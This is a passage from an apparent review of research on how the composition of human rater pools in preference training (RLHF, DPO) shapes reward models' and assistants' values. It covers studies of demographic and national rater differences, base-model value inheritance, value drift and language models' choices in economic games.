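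The last test replaced onions with money. The AI agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step. The AI agent receives about 1.25 units per step, which roughly covers its average expenses of 1.2, but the poorer agent receives only about 0.25 and soon runs out without help. At each step, the AI agent either donates 1 unit or keeps what it has. It gets a reward for having money, a smaller reward if the other agent has money, and a penalty if its own balance reaches zero. The agent with the Latino weights donated more often than the one with the White weights.

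This is weak evidence of generalisation. The researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money", and transferred the weights accordingly. An agent that gets more than three times the reward for keeping someone else solvent will naturally donate more. A stronger test, which the researchers suggest as future work, would be to have Latino and White people play the donation game and see whether they differ as the agents do. As a reason for caution, the researchers cite an earlier study by Cronk, in which Maasai men in East Africa played the trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

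The players had little to lose by helping, because they received the same payment however many soups they delivered. Giving away an onion meant losing points and time but no money. Oliveira and colleagues think this may have widened the gap between the groups, but it also makes the game more like rating.

The bigger difference is that the agents had an easier learning problem than a reward model does. The researchers chose inputs that included whether the other chef had an onion, so the network could represent regard for others directly. A reward model has to pick out such a feature from all the other ways in which two texts differ. The agents also did not start from a base model whose existing values could outweigh the players', and they learned from what people did, whereas a reward model learns from what people approve of. The experiment supports the third premise, that training transmits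 a difference between groups, but under very favourable conditions and for two groups within one country.

### Ratings from the United States and Germany

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary preference training. In the study, 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States or Germany, rated a language model's responses to prompts about gender, some of them openly hostile. The researchers used a model without safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, which gave raters real differences to judge. Each participant rated five responses for five qualities on a five-point scale. German participants read translations.

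Two of the qualities, toxicity and emotional awareness, come fairly close to regard for others. Toxicity covers rudeness, threats and attacks on groups of people. Emotional awareness means recognising and considering the user's feelings. Neither measures how much weight a response gives to the interests of other people whom the user's plans would affect.

Groups within the sample rated the same material differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The paper describes the last figure as ratings "44% higher", which overstates the difference. If 40% of White participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 49% of Black participants agreed.

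The paper's supplement also compares the two countries. After controlling for gender, age, politics and ethnicity, Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, though helpfulness came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.07). The two countries may still differ, since the toxicity data are compatible with a gap as large as the one between men and women. A large difference was also never very likely, because both countries are rich and Western. But the result resembles those from D3 and Community Alignment, where people also differed much more within countries than between them.

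Ali and colleagues compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters, but did not train separate models on German and American ratings. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a pair to fine-tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters by DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average difference across the seven models.

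| Groups compared | Quality | How the second group rated responses | Score of models trained on the first group, minus the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | More emotionally aware | +0.049 |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | More emotionally aware | +0.046 |
| Female and male | Toxicity | Less toxic | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Fine-tuning on the whole pool's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the choice of group made more than half as much difference. Fine-tuning on the whole pool's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between female and male raters.

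The effects also appeared only in the quality that people had rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were not significantly more emotionally aware than those trained on men's. When raters judged emotional awareness, the models' toxicity did not differ significantly between liberal and conservative raters or between White and Black raters. If this holds more generally, a rater pool with unusual views about insults won't necessarily produce a model that responds unusually to questions about sharing money.

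### Why lenient raters produced lower-scoring models

In all three comparisons, the more lenient group's ratings produced the lower-quality model by the judge's standard. Black raters gave responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. The same happened with conservatives. Men found less to object to, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic.

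One reason is that DPO learns from comparisons between responses, so a rater's general habit of giving high marks cancels out. Black raters' higher average is therefore no reason to expect a model trained on their ratings to be more emotionally aware.

The models may have scored lower because lenient ratings contain less information about the distinctions the models still had to learn. Suppose responses range from 1 (cold) to 5 (very attentive). A lenient rater agrees that anything from 3 up is emotionally aware, and a strict rater agrees only from 4 up. The lenient rater's answers help tell a 2 from a 3, while the strict rater's help tell a 3 from a 4. A model that already writes 3s will improve only by learning from the strict rater. Whether this happened depends on how the researchers turned single ratings into pairs. The supplement describes the preferred response as the one with the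 higher rating but doesn't explain how they matched ratings from different people.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also be responsible. It classified each response as emotionally aware or not, by its own standard. If that standard is closer to the one White or liberal raters use, models trained on those raters' ratings will score higher even if every model has learned its own group's standard equally well. Ali and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. That is weak evidence about whether Black or conservative raters would agree with the judge.

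Careless rating seems a less likely cause, because Black raters agreed with one another about toxicity somewhat more than White raters did (0.44 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper doesn't give the same figures for emotional awareness, though.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the model has adopted the raters' values. New raters from each group could settle this by comparing responses from both models. If Black raters found the model trained on Black raters' data more emotionally aware, and White raters found the opposite, each model would have learned its own group's standard.

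### Keeping disagreement in the data

In the same study, about three people rated each response, and they disagreed on 85% of the responses. Ali and colleagues therefore tested five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
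| One rating per response, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement among raters as useful information rather than noise.

The amount of data probably explains some of this. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity discards most responses. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one per response. An average still reflects a dissenting rater's opinion, which a majority vote discards. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than choosing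 one rater.

These technical choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Replacing majority votes with the full set of ratings changed the score by 0.084, and using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one changed it by 0.044. Replacing male raters with female raters changed it by 0.035. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

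The experiment measured average toxicity, so it can't show whether a minority's views survived training. The researchers also didn't combine this experiment with the comparison between groups. In theory, majority voting should widen the gap between models trained on different rater pools, and their ratings could be used to test that.

### Preferences written from survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compared countries using survey data instead of hiring raters. The data came from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. From each of 20 countries, they selected 100 respondents who together matched the population in sex, age and education. They kept questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world.

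A language model then turned each person's answers into preference data. It used the answers and some demographic details to generate situations in which that person might ask for advice. For each situation, it wrote one response that fitted the person's answers and one that conflicted with them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred response advises against joining and recommends reporting the hazards through official channels. The full dataset has about 500,000 such pairs.

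Most of the national differences remained after this rewriting. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using their survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% for guessing.

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 7. They then compared these scores with the country's scores in GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers that rated 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and emphasis on performance. They measured the error as the average distance between the two sets of scores.

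Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%, which was not significant. For India, the researchers also used synthetic pairs based on invented Indian characters to test whether the survey answers were necessary.

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
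| About 5,000 pairs based on invented characters | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| About 5,000 pairs based on survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| About 18,000 pairs based on survey answers | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The same amount of data without the survey answers had less than half the effect, so the answers clearly helped. The gains were smaller with other base models. For Brazil, the error fell by 6.7% and 6.0% in two versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for those versions.

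People in India and Japan also noticed the difference. The researchers showed 104 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of responses and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model's response was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance. These figures probably overstate how noticeable the difference would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores were furthest apart.

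### From survey answers to real raters

PLURAL shows that preference training can teach a model some of a country's values. But the researchers assigned each preference from a survey answer, and nobody in India or Japan read the two responses and chose one. The study therefore doesn't show that an ordinary rater pool would pass on those values. The researchers assumed the second premise, that people who differ in surveys also differ when they judge texts.

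The pairs were also unlike ordinary preference data. The researchers instructed the model that wrote them to take sides, so the two responses in each pair differed widely in values. Zhang and colleagues' simulated rater had barely changed the models when the responses were sampled ordinarily. Each PLURAL model also learned from only one country's preferences.

In a comparison that bears more directly on human raters, Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on choices that Indian and Brazilian participants had made in Community Alignment. They kept only conversations the participants had started themselves, because the instructions had encouraged people to raise subjects that mattered to them. Training on this data moved the model moderately closer to India's GLOBE scores but not to Brazil's. There were about three times as many training pairs as in PLURAL for India and nearly twice as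 many for Brazil, so the amount of data was not the problem.

A second group of 72 evaluators compared the two kinds of model directly. Indians chose the PLURAL model's response as more typical of their country 62% of the time, and Brazilians did so 52% of the time. So real choices can carry some national signal, at least for India, but apparently less than preferences constructed to contain it. Community Alignment's responses were meant to contrast with one another, so choices between ordinary responses would probably carry even less of it.

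### Kindness and the distance between countries

On average, the PLURAL models moved closer to their countries on seven of the nine GLOBE dimensions. They hardly changed on gender egalitarianism and moved further away on humane orientation, the dimension closest to regard for others. It measures how far a society encourages people to be fair, generous and kind to others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training already in the model may have kept gender egalitarianism from changing, but they offer no explanation for humane orientation. Safety training may have affected that dimension too, though it would more naturally explain a lack of change than a change in the wrong direction.

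The five trained models were also much more alike than the countries they were meant to represent. The average distance between two countries across the nine dimensions was 0.494 points, while the average distance between two trained models was 0.089, or 18% as much. Much of the fall in error therefore probably came from a shared shift away from the original model's values, and less from learning how countries such as India and Japan differ.

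For pool composition, the distance between models matters more than the fall in error, because a developer who replaces Indian raters with Japanese ones wants to know how different the resulting models would be. In this experiment, each model was trained on data from a single country, using pairs written to express values, yet the distance between models was less than a fifth of the distance between countries. This figure is rough, because the training data came from a survey of the public and the GLOBE scores came from managers. It was higher when the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred responses instead of using DPO, at 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

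### Small national groups in PRISM

PRISM records real people's choices between ordinary chatbot responses, which is closer to what developers collect. But most of its national groups are very small. Kirk and colleagues report that about a quarter of the 1,500 participants lived in the United States. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, and decided not to train national models on the dataset.

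The most encouraging result comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), whose method resembles inverse reinforcement learning but produces sentences instead of numbers. It infers a short list of principles that would explain a set of choices, then tests whether a language model following those principles makes the same choices. A model following principles inferred from one group of PRISM participants reproduced that group's choices well, but not another group's.

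The choice of data makes it hard to tell whether this result shows that the groups held different values. In all 30 pairs the researchers used from one group, the participant had preferred a response from Mistral's model. In all 80 pairs they used from the other, the participant had rejected a response from Llama 2. The principles may therefore describe the distinctive traits of those two models more than those of the participants.

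*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models on the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. The researchers left out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose participants they took to represent majority opinion. A single global reward model predicted the choices with an average accuracy of 62.55%. The best method in the comparison raised this to 63.01%. Accuracy rose most in Israel, by 2.8 percentage points, and fell by 1.7 points in Canada.

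An average gain of less than half a point suggests that knowing which of these countries a person comes from does little to improve a reward model. But some countries had as few as 21 respondents, which may have been too little data to learn a national difference. Another small, informal experiment trained a model with only half a billion parameters on about 600 neutral PRISM pairs per country from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The model did not reliably match the opinion survey answers of its raters' country.

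PRISM's method of collecting ratings also makes weak results more likely. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that in every turn after the first, participants saw two responses from the model they had initially liked best. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so about 70% of the turns compared a model with itself. This left participants from different countries few opportunities to disagree about values.

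## How much of a reward model's values comes from its base model

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and usually on examples of good answers too. It may therefore favour some values over others before it trains on any rater's choices. If those inherited values are strong enough, hiring raters in different countries will make little difference to its scores.

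### How researchers measure a reward model's values

A reward model produces only scores, so researchers study its values by writing a question, supplying possible answers and comparing the scores it gives them.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used exhaustive token search, which scores every word and word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked where words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists ranked. One dictionary covers agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and friendship). The other covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

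Care and fairness are the closest of these to regard for others. Communion is further away, because someone can love their family but care nothing for strangers. A high score for the word "compassion" doesn't prove that the reward model would favour a response that treats a third party kindly.

For *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle had seven open reward models score the answers to multiple-choice survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Elle converted the scores into percentages with a formula like the Bradley–Terry one and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each answer. In a similar comparison with participants in PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is perfect. How well a model matched people depended mostly on the model, but on the Pew questions, ranking demographic groups by how well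 a model matched them gave a similar order for all seven (average correlation 0.67). Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

How well a reward model matches the survey answers depends partly on how far apart its scores are. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B. A model that scores A 0.4 points higher matches them almost perfectly, because the formula converts that gap to 60% and 40%. A model that scores A 4 points higher gets 98% and 2%, so it matches badly, although both models favour the same answer. The surveys also cover politics, science and personal relationships, so a model's overall match is weak evidence of its regard for others.

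A third method checks how often a reward model agrees with the choices of particular groups of users. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine reward models and the participants in PRISM. Two of the models shared a base model but were trained on different preference data. The gap in agreement between the best- and worst-served regions was 8.1 percentage points for one model and 5.1 for the other. For religious groups, the gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points. This is some evidence that preference data matters even with the same base model. But a gap between groups may again come from their different prompts, and agreement reflects everything people like in a response, including its style.

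The fourth method uses cultural test sets. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. For each prompt, the reward model must score the one culturally appropriate response above three others. The best model did this 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Prompts about values, which were based on World Values Survey questions, were the hardest.

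A model can pass such a test by knowing what people in Thailand tend to believe, even if it gives those beliefs no weight when a prompt doesn't mention Thailand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also changed either the cultural content of a response or only its language, wording and cultural labels. The weaker models' scores changed more when these surface features changed than when the content did. The test therefore measures cultural knowledge at best, and hardly measures regard for others.

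### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues applied their word-scoring method to ten leading open reward models. Six had started from Llama and four from Gemma, Google's family of open models. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. The table shows whether the Llama-based or Gemma-based reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

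| Kind of word | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

A real difference in values should reverse when the question is reversed, as the differences in agency, communion and care did. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, one model family ranked the words higher whatever the question, which may have more to do with the words than with values. The differences in agency and communion were medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

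On regard for others, Gemma-based models favoured care, while Llama-based models favoured fairness, though less consistently. The Llama-based models also gave high scores to words about communion. On average, 3.67 of their ten highest-scoring words were about communion and 2.33 about agency, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

Comparing these ten models can't show whether the base model is responsible, because different developers trained them on different data. Three of the four Gemma-based models also had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 nouns as answers. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the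 pretrained-only versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. As in DPO, the score depends on the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor removes words that neither model would use. For example, a word with probabilities of 10% and 60% scores 0.63. A nonsense fragment with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, but its score is practically zero.

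Among more than 85,000 words and fragments, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models don't seem to be more neutral.

### How much preference data it takes

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Each Llama model had a Gemma counterpart trained on the same preference data with the same settings. The researchers used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

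The difference between the two reward models trained on the same Skywork data was largest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then stopped shrinking before it closed. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model moved the other way, raising its scores for "families" and "compromises".

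Training on more preference pairs reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and it mattered little which dataset the pairs came from. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference.

That figure doesn't apply to every base model. Reward models trained from Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did, and the gap between them and the others had not closed after about 100,000 pairs. With the Skywork data, it seemed to widen during training. The researchers also examined Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and these still differed strikingly, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

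OpenAI's data for InstructGPT probably included more than 100,000 pairs, since at least six pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts makes roughly 200,000 before excluding ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap considerably, so they contain less information than 200,000 separate comparisons. Christian and colleagues also used one question and one-word answers to measure the effect of training, on small models in which they adjusted only a limited set of added parameters. Changing how a large reward model judges advice about a neighbour could take a quite different number of pairs.

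### Why ordinary preference pairs change so little

The number of pairs matters less if few of them involve a choice between values. Suppose a reward model's score includes a term v × g, where g is how generous a response is and v is the weight the model gives to generosity. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair changes v in proportion to

(1 − P) × (g of the preferred response − g of the rejected response)

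where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the two responses are equally generous, the second factor is zero and the pair leaves v where it was. A hundred thousand such pairs would leave the inherited weight on generosity untouched, except through other features that happen to go along with it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *Value Drifts*, tested how much this happens in practice. They followed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

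Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. In the other set, Alpaca, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training on it raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed its probability of a neutral one.

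Preference training then did much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI feedback. They trained with DPO, its relative SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is a little too strong for some topics, since training on UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

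The researchers attribute this to the small gap in values between preferred and rejected responses in these datasets, which took similar stances and differed mostly in length, tone and writing style. The average gap could also be small because raters disagreed and their choices cancelled out, in which case a different pool might produce a larger one. But if most pairs differ only in style, as the researchers report, a new pool would have little to disagree about.

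To see whether a wider gap would change the result, they had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then labelled either all the supportive responses or all the opposing ones as preferred.

| Algorithm | Change in support for immigration when training favoured support |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| DPO | +0.53 |

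When training favoured opposition to immigration instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because supervised fine-tuning had left it unlikely to oppose immigration. PPO barely moved the model in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the model changed more when the penalty was weakened.

The PPO result may reflect the assistant more than the reward model. A reward model trained on such one-sided pairs could easily have learned to score supportive answers higher, while the penalty could have kept those scores from changing the assistant's answers. Bhatia and colleagues measured the assistants' stances but did not report how the reward models scored each side.

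Supervised fine-tuning gives raters a second way to influence a model. OpenAI's labellers could have passed their values to InstructGPT through the example answers they wrote, before any reward model existed. Models trained on WildChat may have absorbed labellers' values indirectly, because GPT-3.5 had itself learned from human feedback. A study that changes only the raters who compare responses could therefore underestimate the total influence of the people hired to write examples and compare responses.

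### Mixing two groups' opinions

*Value Drifts* used preferences that all pointed in the same direction. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) instead varied the mix of two groups' opinions, which is closer to changing the makeup of a rater pool.

The researchers took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave opposing answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they made 11 training sets, in which the first group's answer counted as correct in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on half of the questions, reworded in 25 ways, and kept the other half for testing.

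All the models began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The table shows how much more the models leaned towards the larger group than the training data did, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three divisions. A negative figure means they leaned less than the data did.

| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
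| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 |
| Then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Then DPO and GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Then GRPO and DPO | +13 | −9 |

If 70% of the examples took one group's side, a model would typically take that side on about 85% of the covered questions after supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of this exaggeration comes from counting only each model's most likely answer, since a model that gives an answer a 60% probability counts as choosing it every time. The exaggeration was smaller but still present when the researchers used the full probabilities. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

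Reward models mostly score responses to prompts that no rater has seen, so the new questions are a better guide to them. On those questions, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction, but less than the mix did. A change in a rater pool may therefore have a weaker effect on unfamiliar prompts than on the ones raters judged.

Liu and colleagues also tested how a model's existing partisan lean affects further training. They used supervised fine-tuning to produce 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that nearly always sided with Democrats. They then trained each version again on every mix. A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely erased the original lean, and a roughly balanced mix made any version neutral. With DPO, a balanced mix left each version close to where it had started, and strongly partisan versions became neutral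 only when a clear majority of the new examples favored the other party. With GRPO, some versions did not become neutral on any mix.

DPO produces this result because, when raters split evenly between two responses, the best-fitting difference in implicit scores is zero, so the assistant keeps its original odds of giving one response over the other. A developer who balances a rater pool and trains with DPO will therefore preserve any imbalance the base model had.

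New leanings were also easier to undo if they contradicted earlier ones. Some models sided with Democrats after three stages of training. Training them further on Republican answers reversed 83% of the pro-Democratic answers in models that had first leaned Republican, and 28% in models that had leaned Democratic from the start.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about base models. First, the researchers installed the starting opinions themselves, because the untrained models chose the first option listed at least 95% of the time and so had no measurable opinions. Opinions absorbed over trillions of words of pretraining might be harder to shift. Second, the training answers came from survey majorities, so no rater compared two responses.

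### Language models in economic games

Researchers have also had language models play the games that economists use to measure regard for others. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 decisions per game from each of four models with existing data from human players.

| Model | Dictator game: amount given | Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | Public goods game: contribution |
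|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher than people | Lower | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | No clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Higher | Lower | Lower |

Three of the four models gave more than people did in the dictator game. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 and also finds that language models are usually fairer or more cooperative than people. There are exceptions, including a Llama 3 model that cooperated less. Nearly all the models in these studies are now old, so the results may not hold for current models.

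GPT-4o's choices don't look like those of a generous person. As a dictator it always gave away $50 of $100, and as a responder it was always willing to accept $1 of $100. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, giving half requires a β (aversion to being ahead) of at least 0.5, and accepting $1 requires an α (aversion to being behind) of about 0.01 or less. A player with these values would mind being ahead at least about 50 times as much as being behind, whereas people, in the pooled estimates, mind being behind more.

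Teo attributes this to language models reproducing the textbook solutions to well-known games. That would explain why the model accepts $1, as a selfish responder would, but not why it gives away $50, which a selfish dictator would keep. The model may instead have learned a different convention for each situation, sharing equally when it has the power and not turning down money when it is offered. The choices also depend on the question format, since 55% of the results changed significantly when Wang and colleagues had models pick from a list of amounts instead of naming one.

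It would be tempting to conclude that generous models had generous raters. But a model's generosity could come from any stage of its training:

- Pretraining text includes many discussions of fairness, and of these very games.
- Example answers may come from employees, contractors or another language model.
- Written principles and AI feedback may have replaced human judgements about harm.
- Raters may have preferred considerate answers, or simply followed instructions to do so.

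A model can acquire values even from unrelated training data. Liu and colleagues had models with opposing opinions answer 5,000 questions from standard tests, including a school mathematics test, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' social and political leanings. A developer that trains on the output of another company's model may therefore end up with a model influenced by raters it never hired, and neither company could tell this from its records.

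Without knowing the training data or the makeup of the rater pool, outsiders can't separate these causes. Someone with access to a model's intermediate versions could test each one in the dictator game. If giving rose only during preference training, that would suggest the preference data caused the increase. To attribute it to the raters' backgrounds, the developer would also have to repeat that stage with a different rater pool.

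### When raters outweigh the base model

Two rater pools can still produce different reward models when the base model has strong values. Suppose one pool's choices imply that the considerate response should score 0.4 higher than the alternative, another's imply that it should score 0.4 lower, and training moves a reward model halfway from its inherited lead to the pool's. If the inherited lead is 0, the two reward models end up with leads of 0.2 and −0.2. If it is 2, they end up with 1.2 and 0.8. The gap between them is 0.4 either way, half the gap between the pools, because training only went halfway. But when the inherited lead is 2, both reward models score the considerate response higher, so the difference between the pools doesn't change which response wins.

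Christian and colleagues' results suggest that when the gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models closes, the preference data has largely replaced the values they inherited from their base models, at least for agency and communion. That took about 100,000 ordinary pairs for those two families and more for Qwen. Pairs whose two responses express very different values probably work much faster. The PLURAL models moved measurably closer to India's values after training on about 5,000 pairs written to express those values.

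The base model has a second influence, through the assistant. Even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, optimisation of strength k (higher with a weaker penalty) only multiplies the assistant's starting odds of giving one response over another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power k. The table shows how large a majority of raters' choices must go against the assistant's usual response before the assistant gives both responses equally often.

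| How often the assistant starts with its usual response | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% | 67% |

With weak optimisation, raters' preferences have to be as one-sided as the base model's to reverse them. With strong optimisation, a modest majority of raters is enough, provided the assistant sometimes writes the response they prefer, since a reward model can't reinforce a response it never scores.

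The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold when the pairs offer a real choice between values, there are many such pairs, the penalty is weak and the base model has no strong leaning of its own. Ordinary preference data meets the first condition poorly. Developers also train their models to avoid harm, so on many prompts about other people's welfare the assistant probably starts near the bottom of the table. A change in the rater pool that moved support for the considerate response from 55% to 45% would not come close to reversing those answers. It could still reverse the answers to closer questions, such as whether to favour a friend over a stranger, if the base model has no settled view.

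A direct test would train a reward model from each of two base models on the choices of raters in each of two countries, using the same contrasting responses. If the scores for considerate responses differed more between countries than between base models, the raters would have had more influence than the base models. Christian and colleagues did not vary the raters' countries, and Ali and colleagues did not train separate models for each country.

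## What weight raters' values should have and how pools are chosen

Even if the makeup of the rater pool has only a modest effect, developers have to decide whom to hire and what to do when raters disagree with them or with each other. Both decisions depend on what the raters are hired to do.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can play, namely extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge, so designers who disagree with an answer can overrule it. Under evidence, raters know something the designers don't, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. If they disagree with the designers, the designers have reason to reconsider. Under authority, raters decide the matter because of whom they represent,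 much as a legislature does, whether or not their answer is correct.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | A majority vote is usually enough |
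| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share of raters who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the starting point |

Coyne classes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as "extension" because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early work is closer to "evidence", since its crowd workers mostly used their own judgement.

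A developer who screens out raters for disagreeing with its staff can't then claim that the remaining raters speak for the public. Coyne warns that such a claim could shift the blame for harmful outputs onto raters even though the developer made the important decisions.

Vague instructions can also lead raters to judge by different standards. If raters are told only to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another their own opinion, and a third what they think most people believe.

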